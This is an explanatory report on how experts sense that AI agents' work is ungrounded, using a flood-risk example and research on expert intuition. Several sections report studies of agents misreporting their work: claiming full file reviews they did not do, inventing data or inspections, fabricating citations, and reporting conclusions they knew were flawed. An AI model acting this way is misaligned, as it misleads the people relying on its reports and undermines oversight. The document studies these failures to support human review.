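# How Experts Notice Ungrounded AI Work, and Whether the Skill Survives Reliance on AI

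## Grounded work, ungrounded work and expert cues

AI agents are software that works through a task in many steps and returns a finished result, such as a report, program, analysis or plan. Work is *grounded* when its claims trace back to something a person or machine consulted, measured, ran or observed. It is *ungrounded* when its claims lack that support, even if they happen to be true. People who know a field well sometimes suspect that work is ungrounded before checking any of it, and they may not be able to say what made them suspicious.

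### What an AI agent is and what its reader sees

An agent combines a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, with tools. In *Sapien* (2026), tools are functions that gather information (reading an email) or act on the world (making a bank transfer), and a control program called the harness runs everything in a loop. At each step, the harness gives the model the task and the history of tool calls and results. The model then either makes another tool call or marks the task complete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of products on the market, counts a system as an agent if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general request.

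Real runs take far more than three steps. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks and logged an average of 92 steps per run. The formal model in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats these steps as a black box to the user, who can judge only the final report. A client can question a human analyst about a figure, but according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files. Access to the logs only partly solves this, because agents produce intermediate actions faster than a person can meaningfully review them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

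### An invented case: the flood-risk report

Suppose an insurer asks an agent for a flood-risk report on a small office building. The agent opens the public flood map and the records of the nearest river gauge. It reads no survey of the building, and nobody goes there. The report that comes back contains these statements, all in the same even tone:

| Statement in the report | What lies behind it | Grounded? | True? |
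|---|---|---|---|
| The site has a 1% yearly chance of river flooding | The agent read this off the flood map | Yes | Yes, if the map is current |
| The river peaked at 4.10 m at the gauge in 2014 | The agent read the gauge record | Yes | Yes, if the gauge worked |
| The ground floor is 0.45 m above the street | Nothing; the figure is common for offices of that age | No | Unknown |
| An inspection on 12 March found no damp | Nothing; nobody visited | No | No inspection took place; the damp is unknown |
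| The overall risk is low | The floor height and the inspection | No | Unknown |

If a surveyor later measures the floor at exactly 0.45 m, the statement was true, but it was still ungrounded when the insurer relied on it. A grounded figure can also be wrong, as the 1% figure would be if engineers had rerouted a stream since the map was drawn up.

Researchers on text generation made the same distinction before agents were common. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". They leave the question of whether *P* is right to a separate assessment. The grading instructions in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) apply this distinction to agents, counting a claim as grounded if it matches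 the tool outputs the agent received, whether or not it is objectively correct. In the wider sense, groundedness also includes support from measurements, test runs and site visits, which may not be text.

### Ungrounded, false, and written by AI

On some tasks, ungrounded work is very often right. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and the data needed to answer them. Agents running Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any data. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the dataset. The agent's output stated that the gene was missing, then gave PECAM1 as the answer, as the only option left, and the answer received full marks on the benchmark.

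Ungrounded claims are more likely to be wrong. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some 15 to 20% of the claims made by web-searching assistants had no traceable source in the pages the assistants had retrieved. These claims had the lowest factuality scores. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84, against 3.47 for claims with a matching citation. Because this is a difference of degree, showing that a claim is ungrounded gives a reader reason to check it but does not refute it.

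Failure to find support for a number is even weaker evidence that the number is ungrounded. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that traces numbers in agent-written papers to the agent's own result files. Human annotators judged that most of the numbers it could not certify were in fact traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other.

AI authorship is also separate from groundedness, since an agent can produce almost entirely grounded work. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a deployed customer-support agent that did so. Assessors compared the facts in its answers with the documents and records available to it. A version trained to imitate past human replies made unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers. After further training that rewarded claims backed by retrieved evidence, the figure was 0.6%. An AI wrote all of these answers, so even a perfect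 detector of AI text would not have helped to find the ones with unsupported claims.

Experts are poor at recognising AI-made work. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), only 3 of 16 experts identified the AI-made design of a software interface, and several of the others took its consistency as a sign that an experienced human had made it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Neither result measures how well these experts would notice that nobody had checked a claim.

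### Why the text alone does not settle it

Another agent could have found the figure in a survey of the office building and written the same sentence about the floor. Only that agent's sentence would be grounded, because the agent looked up the figure before writing it.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The leading models of late 2025 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and the researchers could see no difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote when given a real image.

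Wording that points to a source does not show that there was one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) covers 368,644 exchanges between users and chatbots. Phrases that attribute a claim to some authority appeared in 31.9% of the responses and explicit web addresses in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The ratio is rough because the program that detected attributions was right only about two times in three, and the stored records may have lost links that users saw. Correcting for the program's errors lowers the estimate to somewhere between 10 and 20 to 1.

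Zhang and Li argue that even a full log may not show whether an agent's answer depended on the data. They prove this by showing that any record of steps and the resulting answer could have come from either of two agents given the same data, only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. Anyone who sees only that run must score the two agents the same. Zhang and Li therefore alter the evidence and run the agent again. They credit a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows it when it is reversed. By that standard, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%.

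This is stricter than tracing a claim to something consulted, because it requires the evidence to have made a difference. A log of the flood-risk run would show that the agent never opened a survey, but if it had opened one, the log could not show whether the 0.45 m came from the survey or from habit. The biology questions were also a hard case, because the models had already learned about the famous genes. When the researchers hid the gene names, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

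### The main forms of missing grounding

**Invented sources.** The flood-risk report might cite a county drainage study that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The share they could not match had risen since language models came into use, and from the excess they estimate 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 across four collections of papers. Most of the affected papers contained a few false references among many real ones. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), by a team that builds agents for earth science, reports an audit of one literature review in which 7 of the 21 cited identifiers had never appeared in the agent's search results.

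**Invented data or measurements.** The same team caught agents using a random-number generator to fill variables named like climate-model output after a download had failed. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that received an empty dataset and reported 2,400 rows, a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a speed of 1,487 revolutions per minute. Misattributed numbers may be more common than invented ones, though. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The equivalent in the flood case would be a floor height copied from the survey of the building next door. Searching the files for the number is a poor check for this error, because it accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed values.

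**Tests and inspections reported but not carried out.** The visit of 12 March has a close counterpart in medicine. *Beyond human ears* reports that programs that write up consultations from audio have documented examinations that never occurred. Guo and colleagues studied the general pattern by disabling the tool for reading files or asking for documents that did not exist, then comparing each final report with the actual steps. They looked for cases where the task would be judged complete from the report but failed from the steps. With the file reader disabled, the share of runs that failed to mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for the best of 11 models to 97.5% for the worst. Guo and colleagues call this deception. *MCAIR* (2026) makes the same comparison but avoids that term, because a guessed default or an undisclosed substitute source misleads the user whatever its cause.

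The earlier results came from 2025 models under sabotage. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve newer models on file-review tasks that they could have completed. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one assigned file untouched, even though accessing a single line counted as touching a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

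**General knowledge presented as knowledge of this case.** The 0.45 m figure is an example, because it describes offices of a certain age in general but the report presents it as a fact about one office. *ACCORD* (2026), which examines agents' failures in simulated apps and households, suggests that agents treat looking things up as optional when they are confident enough in their prior guess. One agent, asked to delete a payment card across several applications, deleted it in one and assumed that no other application stored a card. Training can reduce this tendency. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training cut models' rate of answers based on missing or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but also led them to refuse some questions when the image was good.

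**Conclusions stronger than the results.** The agent never looked at drainage or basement access, so "The overall risk is low" would be too strong a conclusion even if the floor height were sound. Fei and colleagues found conclusions that the method did not support in 77.5% of their 800 runs. In 82.5%, the agent noted a critical flaw during its own review and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge did most of this labelling, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 50 runs was good but imperfect.

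In their comparison of eight systems, invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest systems, but unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight. As agents improve, readers may therefore find fewer fake references but about as many unsupported claims.

### Cues and tacit knowledge

A *cue* is a feature or omission in the work that makes an observer think a problem is more or less likely. A flood engineer might notice that a report names no inspector, or that it gives a floor height without the reference level a survey would normally include. These omissions don't prove that anything is wrong, because some surveyors write careless reports. An agent can also make up an inspector's name or a date, so a report that includes them may still be ungrounded. Other features, such as fluent prose or a long list of citations, reassure the reader without showing that anyone checked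 the work.

Much of this knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people use it without normally putting it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s and later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. A *tacit cue* is one that an expert acts on but would probably leave out if asked to list their cues.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 neonatal intensive-care nurses about infants they had suspected of developing necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Textbooks of the time listed mainly abdominal signs and did not separate early signs from late ones. The nurses also watched for changes in colour and activity, pauses in breathing, and what they called the "look" of the baby. Almost any of these signs can have a harmless cause when it occurs alone. One or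 two early abdominal signs made an experienced nurse start to wonder and look for more, and two or more together with signs of infection usually led her to call a doctor.

So experts can know useful cues that their textbooks lack, and a patient interviewer can help them put at least some of these into words. The study is less informative about who has the skill, because nurses with one to three years in intensive care differed little from the veterans. It also relied on remembered incidents and did not measure how often such suspicions were right. Finally, the nurses could observe the baby directly, whereas the reader of an agent's report has a description written by the system whose work is in doubt.

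### What remains to be found out

Few studies directly address how people notice ungrounded agent work. Research on agents has mostly measured how often their reports differ from what they did, and the researchers had logs and files that ordinary readers lack. Mitchell and colleagues write that how to make human oversight effective is underexplored in the design of current agents.

It is therefore unclear which cues experienced readers use to spot ungrounded work, or how well those cues distinguish it from work that is merely terse or badly written. If the cues work, teachers would want to know whether novices can learn them, and organisations would want to know whether a written check could do the same job. People who let agents do the work may also lose the experience that the cues came from. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from related tasks, such as spotting errors in a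 text, finding polyps during a colonoscopy or reviewing code. A polyp is visible on the screen to a sufficiently skilled observer, but a reader in the flood case has to notice that the report lacks a survey.

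## How experts notice trouble, and how researchers find out what they noticed

An engineer who hesitates over the floor height in the flood-risk report has read many surveys, and something in this one does not match them. Psychologists have studied this kind of noticing since the 1980s as part of *naturalistic decision making*, the study of how experienced people make real decisions under time pressure, with high stakes and incomplete information. They mostly studied fire commanders, nurses, pilots and military officers, who could watch events for themselves, whereas the engineer is reading a report. Their findings about how expertise works therefore apply to the engineer more directly than the particular cues they collected.

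### Recognising a familiar situation

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues asked fire commanders how they had deployed their crews at the most difficult urban fires they had faced. Klein reports in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1993) that the commanders insisted they hardly ever compared options. The standard advice on decisions was to weigh many options against one another, and Klein's team had expected commanders in a hurry to weigh only two.

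Klein's explanation is the *recognition-primed decision* model, which works like this:

1. The commander recognises the situation as an example of a familiar type.
2. Recognition brings four things to mind: the cues that matter, the events to expect next, the goals that make sense, and the usual way to respond.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the usual response here. If it would work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, or drops it and imagines the next most plausible response.
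4. If events then violate the expectations, the commander looks for more information and reconsiders what type of situation this is.

The last step matters most for noticing ungrounded work. A newcomer who does not know what a fire should do next will not notice when it does something else, so Klein treats expectations as the mark of an experienced decision maker.

In harder cases, when no single pattern fits immediately, people test an explanation by trying to tell it as a story. Klein describes the commander of an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian fighters circled ever closer, and one locked its fire-control radar onto an American ship, which would have justified shooting. The commander tried to imagine a story in which the pilots meant to attack, but he could not explain why they would fly in plain view and keep their radars on even when heading away, given that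 Iran had trouble maintaining those radars. Everything they did fit a story in which they were harassing him. He still set a minimum distance at which he would engage them, and they eventually flew off.

Doctors and nurses also build such stories. ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* summarises interviews with 43 emergency-department clinicians about challenging diagnoses. In 63.3% of the cases, they had linked the symptoms to a possible diagnosis through a story. In 30%, they had listed all the possible diagnoses and ruled each one in or out.

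These findings come from interviews in which people recalled past events. Klein's model also predicts that the first option an experienced person thinks of should already be plausible. This prediction allowed a firmer test, and Klein's group confirmed it in a study of chess players.

### How a frame decides what counts as evidence

Recognition can also mislead. If an agent's report has the headings and tone of a survey, the reader may take it for one and trust it as she would ordinarily trust a survey.

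Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman addressed this problem in 2006 with their data/frame account of sensemaking, the effort to work out what is going on. A *frame* is a structure, such as a story, a map or a plan, that connects observations. A person forms a frame from a few observations, and it then guides what they look for and treat as evidence. When an observation does not fit, the person may explain it away and keep the frame, or they may question the frame, compare it with another, or replace it.

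Suppose the engineer sees that the flood report names no inspector. If she thinks a surveyor wrote the report, she may blame a careless template. If she thinks a program assembled it from a map and a gauge record, the omission suggests that there was no inspector.

The emergency clinicians worried about settling on one explanation too early, often because of past mistakes. Many of them wanted to interpret the data themselves, and one refused to be told that a heart tracing was normal before looking at it. Someone who sees only an agent's report cannot interpret the data first.

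### The first moment of concern

In *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues examined how people first become concerned that events are taking a bad turn, before they know what is wrong. Cowan had proposed in 1986 that discrepancies between what people observe and what they want accumulate until they cross a threshold. Klein and colleagues compared this idea with more than 1,000 incidents collected in earlier interviews, and added eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons.

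In one incident, an experienced nurse was supervising a trainee in a neonatal intensive-care unit. As the nurse walked past a baby, she noticed that its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. She then found an unstable temperature on the chart and saw that the baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after a blood test. She fetched the doctor, who immediately started antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The trainee had thought the baby seemed sleepy. She had also noticed its temperature drop over four readings and had turned up the heat in the incubator.

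The accumulation model does not explain this difference well. The trainee had several discrepancies in front of her but concluded that the baby was cold. The experienced nurse was concerned at first glance, and the signs she found afterwards fitted a pattern she already knew. Klein and colleagues conclude that what counts as a discrepancy depends on a person's experience and how they interpret the situation. Detecting a problem is therefore often the same as seeing the situation in a new way. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical-care nurses based on interviews and observation, found that nurses at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things.

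A problem can also start with something that fails to happen. Klein and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that does not appear when it should. One wildland firefighter described setting "an egg timer in my mind" when things went more slowly than expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. People can notice that an event is missing only if they expected it and had some idea of when it was due. The flood report has no blank space where the survey should be, so it looks complete to a reader who does not know that floor heights come from surveys.

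According to Klein and colleagues, people usually notice a fault only through its symptoms, and only if a sensor, such as their eyes or an instrument, picks those symptoms up. In the flood case, the fault is that nobody measured the floor, and the reader's only sensor is a document written by the agent that skipped the measurement. Klein and colleagues also warn that people may attribute every symptom to the first fault they find and so miss a second, more damaging one. A reader who catches a mistyped river level might assume the odd floor height is also a typo.

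The incidents cannot show how common any of this is. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) based an earlier version of the analysis on 52 incidents chosen because they involved problem detection. In the later version, they did not count how often each pattern occurred, and they offer the results as hypotheses.

### The critical decision method

Klein and his colleagues developed the *critical decision method* to bring out tacit cues. The interviewer takes an expert back through a real incident several times to find out what they noticed and when. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes sessions of up to two hours on a single incident.

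The interviewer asks for an unusual event that called for skill. Klein explains that people do routine work without thinking and have little expertise to bring to something entirely new. In her study of nurses and bowel disease, Militello first asked for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease. She then asked for one in which the suspicion was wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed the disease or mistaken it for something else. A researcher who collected only the successes would not learn how often the same cues had led to false alarms.

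The expert tells the story briefly, and then the interviewer goes through it again to build a timeline of events. Militello marked each point where a nurse's view of the baby had changed. This gave her 117 stages, an average of 3.8 per incident, and she could then see which cues went with mild concern and which with alarm.

On the third pass, the interviewer probes for cues by stopping at each change and asking what the expert was seeing and hearing, what they knew, what they were trying to achieve and what else they could have done. The interviewer has no fixed script and follows up on the answers, but avoids asking why the expert made a judgement.

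The interviewer changes a feature of the incident and asks whether the expert would have decided differently. On the last pass, the expert describes where a less experienced person would have missed or misread a cue.

For a case of ungrounded AI work, an interviewer might adapt the questions as follows:

| Purpose | Question to the person who reviewed the flood report |
|---|---|
| Choose an incident | When did you last suspect that nobody had checked something in an agent's report, and turn out to be right? When were you wrong? When did you miss it? |
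| Build the timeline | Where in the report did you first slow down, and what did you do next? |
| Find the cues | What was on the page at that moment? |
| Find the absences | What did you expect to see there that you did not see? |
| Find the experience behind it | What had you read or done before that made this stand out? |
| Capture the assessment | If a colleague had come in just then, how would you have summed up the report? |
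| Ask "what if" | If the report had named a surveyor, would you still have checked the floor height? |
| Compare with a novice | What would someone in their first month have made of this page? |

Klein's own list of probes has no question about absences, but the work on problem detection gives a reason to add one.

After the interviews, researchers sort the answers into categories, and different readers may sort them differently. Militello had two people independently code 24 of her 117 stages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did.

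### The neonatal nurses

The nurse and the trainee come from a project that Beth Crandall and her colleagues ran in the late 1980s, which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter described in a 1993 paper. Some of the babies in the unit weighed only a few pounds, and starting antibiotics promptly could decide whether they survived an infection. The nurses could often tell that a baby was becoming infected before blood tests showed anything. When the researchers asked how, the nurses said it was experience or intuition.

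Interviews with nurses about specific babies produced a range of cues and patterns. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. It does not give the number of cues or the share that was new. Klein and colleagues put the sample at 19 nurses, while *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* gives 22, with an average of 13 years' experience.

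The head of the unit asked Crandall to come back and teach the staff the cues, even though the same nurses had supplied them. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers. Militello adds that an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific.

Like the bowel-disease study, this study is better evidence that interviews can draw out tacit cues than that the cues predict illness. The nurses at the second hospital may have shared the first group's beliefs, including any mistaken ones. A stronger test would record which cues each baby on a ward showed, including babies who stayed well, and compare those records with later diagnoses.

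Saravanan, Jones and colleagues later combined such interviews with a Delphi study, which seeks consensus among a panel of experts, to design training on sepsis in adults (*Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*). A review, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, found eight nursing studies that had used the method. Five examined the cues and other factors behind nurses' judgements, such as predictions of aggression in patients with brain injuries.

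### Can experts report what drove them?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report the causes of their own judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it had mattered. In a similar example from Kahneman and Klein, people estimate a much higher average price for German cars if they are first asked whether it is more or less than $100,000 than if they are first asked about $30,000. They confidently deny that the first number influenced them.

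The nurse may likewise have reacted to the baby's breathing but later attributed that reaction to its skin. An engineer might say that a missing reference level made her suspicious when it was actually an odd turn of phrase.

Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, but they reply that these interviews do not depend on such explanations. Experts report what they could see at each moment, and researchers infer from many such reports what probably guided the judgement. This helps with the problem of invented reasons, but people can also misremember what they saw, especially once they know how the case ended. Militello cites a study in which people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that such accounts are consistent, but it does not show that they are accurate,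 because people can repeat the same mistaken memory.

Researchers can also test afterwards whether a cue influences an expert by changing it in a series of prepared cases and seeing whether the expert's judgement changes. Klein lists this method, called the lens model, among those for studying expert thinking. It requires no self-report. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg used the diagnoses of 29 clinicians to work out how much weight each gave to 11 scales of a personality test. The resulting formulas almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they were modelled on, because the formulas applied the weights consistently.

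Researchers need cases with known outcomes to test whether a cue indicates trouble, which is a separate question from whether the expert used it. Mottled skin could be a good sign of infection even if it was not what alerted this nurse. For someone who wants to catch ungrounded reports, it matters more that a cue works than that the expert was right about having used it.

### When intuition deserves trust

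Klein spent much of his career studying experts' successes, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. When he and Klein set out to map their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed.

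Kahneman and Klein define intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. They conclude that it becomes skilled under two conditions:

- The environment contains valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next.
- The person has had the opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

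A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and fire commanders see many fires, so they can learn the signs. Long-term political forecasting lacks valid cues, and experienced experts have done no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Cues can be valid without being certain, which is why poker players can become skilled even though the best bet often loses.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he suspected, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

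Confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can produce strong conviction. AI agents can easily write consistent reports. Skill in one part of a job also does not guarantee skill in another. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at recognising signs of fraud.

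### Does reviewing AI work meet the conditions?

Whether valid cues exist depends on what the reviewer can see. A log that shows no survey is strong evidence that a reported floor height is ungrounded. Fluent prose is much weaker evidence that a claim is grounded, as the invented image descriptions in *Mirage* showed. An engineer's knowledge of what surveys normally contain gives her cues of intermediate strength. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions in which expertise developed more readily when the material did not change, so it helps her that a report stays the same while she studies it. But the agents that write the reports change. If newer systems invent fewer references, looking for fake ones becomes less useful to a reviewer who learned to catch them.

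The greater difficulty is getting reliable feedback. The insurer may never measure the floor, and the building may stand for decades without a flood. If someone does measure the floor and the agent's figure is right, the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the agent had checked it. Agents answered most of Zhang and Li's gene questions correctly even without the data, so a reviewer who learned only from whether each answer was right would mostly have learned to trust ungrounded work. A reviewer who rejects a report on a hunch may also never find out whether the hunch was right.

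Some reviewers can check their suspicions quickly. A programmer who doubts that an agent ran a test can run it in minutes, and anyone with access to the agent's log can look for the missing survey as soon as they become suspicious. An organisation could give reviewers more feedback by tracing a sample of claims in every report, including reports that worried nobody, and telling them what it found. Without such feedback, a reviewer's hunch is still a reason to check, but an experienced reviewer's lack of unease is little evidence that the work is grounded.

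### Interviews about AI work

Researchers have begun to use this family of interviews with people who work with advanced automation, mainly to help design the systems. Militello describes a set of questions that colleagues at the research organisation MITRE adapted for teams of humans and machines. Other researchers have since used these questions to study how people monitor activity in space. These studies examine what people need from a machine partner, rather than how a reader comes to suspect that a finished report is ungrounded.

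There is little related research. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed studies of how people handle false or misleading information alongside research on decision making. They found that the decision research, including work on how people use technical systems, had barely examined the particular effects of such information. They also note that people increasingly rely on language models, which often produce convincing errors. Misinformation researchers have mostly asked people to judge whether statements are true, often without real-world context or consequences, but a statement judged true can still be ungrounded.

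Interviewing reviewers about past cases may also be hard. Klein warns that people who get no feedback may not develop expertise and may struggle to recall incidents, because they never learned how those incidents turned out. In the 1990s, Militello and Robert Hutton created an alternative in which the expert works through a simulated incident and then answers the same kinds of questions about it. The technique belongs to a simplified set of methods that they tested with 23 graduate students. After a six-hour workshop, the students got relevant and accurate information from firefighters and naval technicians.

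A study of AI work could give reviewers real agent reports whose logs the researchers had already traced, so the researchers would know which claims were grounded even if the reviewers never found out. The researchers could also record what each reviewer asked to see. In an aviation study that Klein describes, researchers gave pilots a written account of a malfunction and recorded the questions they asked while working out what was wrong. The researchers used those questions to reconstruct how each pilot understood the problem. Similarly, a reviewer who asks for the building survey shows what she thinks is missing, even if she can't explain why she asked.

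## Signs that AI work lacks grounding

Until researchers run such a study, the best evidence about these signs comes from people who were judging AI work for other reasons. Scientists have reviewed agents' answers to questions from the scientists' own research, software developers have described when they intervene in an agent's work, and staff at a research organisation have graded how well agents did the staff's jobs. They were looking for any kind of bad work, so their complaints include poor judgement and confusing prose as well as ungrounded claims.

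The signs that bear on grounding fall into six groups, according to what is missing. A surveyor reading the flood-risk report might notice one from each:

| What is missing | What the surveyor might notice | Who has reported something similar in AI work |
|---|---|---|
| A trail to sources | The floor height has no survey, date or reference level behind it | A scientist reviewing an agent's paper, and researchers checking agents' write-ups |
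| Details that only contact with the case would give | The sentence about the inspection would fit any office | One developer, in a single remark |
| Mess and exceptions | The inspection found no damp, but also no locked room and no unclear reading | Two scientists, about artificial or hand-picked data |
| Fit with known constraints | The floor is 0.45 m above the street, but a photograph shows a level entrance | Research staff, about one experiment |
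| Evidence that a reported step took place | The inspection has no inspector, photographs or meter readings | Many developers, about work that agents wrongly called complete |
| Conclusions in proportion to results | The risk is "low", but the report does not mention drainage or the basement | A scientist reviewing an agent's paper |

Only the evidence from developers comes from a systematic survey. The other reports are closer to anecdotes, although some are very detailed and include logs of what the agent did. Neither the survey nor the other reports measure how often the same signs appear in grounded work.

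### A trail to sources

A writer who hasn't looked something up must leave out the source or invent one. Invented citations are the easiest to catch because anyone can search for the cited paper or court decision. Experts also notice subtler signs, such as a method with no stated source or two conflicting accounts of the same procedure.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth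 of model use and rented processors for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1.

Viet Nguyen, who had led the original work on the detector, asked which statistical procedure had produced the results in the agent's table, because the main text described one and the appendix described another. With either procedure, the detector closely resembled methods other researchers had already published.

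A contradiction in how a paper describes its procedure is reasonable grounds for suspicion, because someone writing from a general idea of how such papers go, rather than from a record of the procedure, may describe a different one each time. In this case, the experiments were real despite the contradiction. Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had supplied code to reproduce their results. In five instances, helper programs started by the main agent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught these before the final draft.

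Another sign is missing credit for earlier work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The agents explained their methods at length but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they were building on it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, based its entry on a partial version of that method without naming it, even though it had searched the project's code for the method's name while it worked.

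A specialist can spot this kind of omission by recognising the method and noticing that its source isn't credited. The missing source was real, so the method had more support than the write-up showed, but the claim that it was new was unsupported.

The length of a reference list is a less reliable sign. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' papers cited 36 and 16 works, while the human papers on the same questions cited 69 and 52. The agents' literature reviews still impressed both reviewers.

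### Details that only contact with the case would give

People who have worked on a particular building, patient or program know facts about it that they could not have guessed from similar ones. A programmer may know, for instance, that a function with an obvious name is obsolete and that the program now uses a different one. An agent that has not checked will tend to assume whatever is usual, as the flood agent did with the floor height. Its work then describes a typical case, and someone who knows the actual one may notice the differences.

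There is little evidence that practitioners use this sign on AI work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. One developer wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", but did not describe how the wrong assumptions came to light.

The survey offers indirect evidence of this. The most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65% of the developers, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. More than half (57%) wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, including 66% of those who had stepped in over a misunderstanding and 40% of the others. The first group seems to have learned that an agent may guess where a colleague would ask. But an agent can also misunderstand a task after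 reading every relevant file, so the 65% doesn't measure how often work was ungrounded.

A sentence that would fit any office gives the surveyor a reason to doubt that the visit happened, but a specific sentence is only weak evidence that it did, because the agent can invent details. A detail is stronger evidence if the agent could not easily have guessed it and the reader either knows it already or can check it.

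### Mess and exceptions

Real data usually contain gaps, odd cases and results that hold in one place but not in another, while invented or generated data contain only the complications their maker thought to include. An expert may therefore become suspicious of data with no such irregularities.

Both reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues objected to material that was too convenient. In the personality paper, the agent had worked mainly with five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa, an author of the human paper, thought they looked hand-picked and noted that the results did not hold for a larger set of ten. Africa also doubted the measurements. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then scored it largely by counting words typical of that trait, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would have scored well.

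In the detector paper, the agent had itself created most of the changes in the data. Its detector scored 0.76 on these artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen could see the drop because the agent reported both scores, but a reader who saw only the first would have had to think to ask for the second. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the same question to an agent running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found and used data with a real change. Its paper had many of the other faults, so this sign would have been less help in judging it.

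Experiments on artificial data can be fully grounded, because the agent ran them and measured the results. Its conclusions about real cases are less well grounded, because it had much less evidence that the results would carry over.

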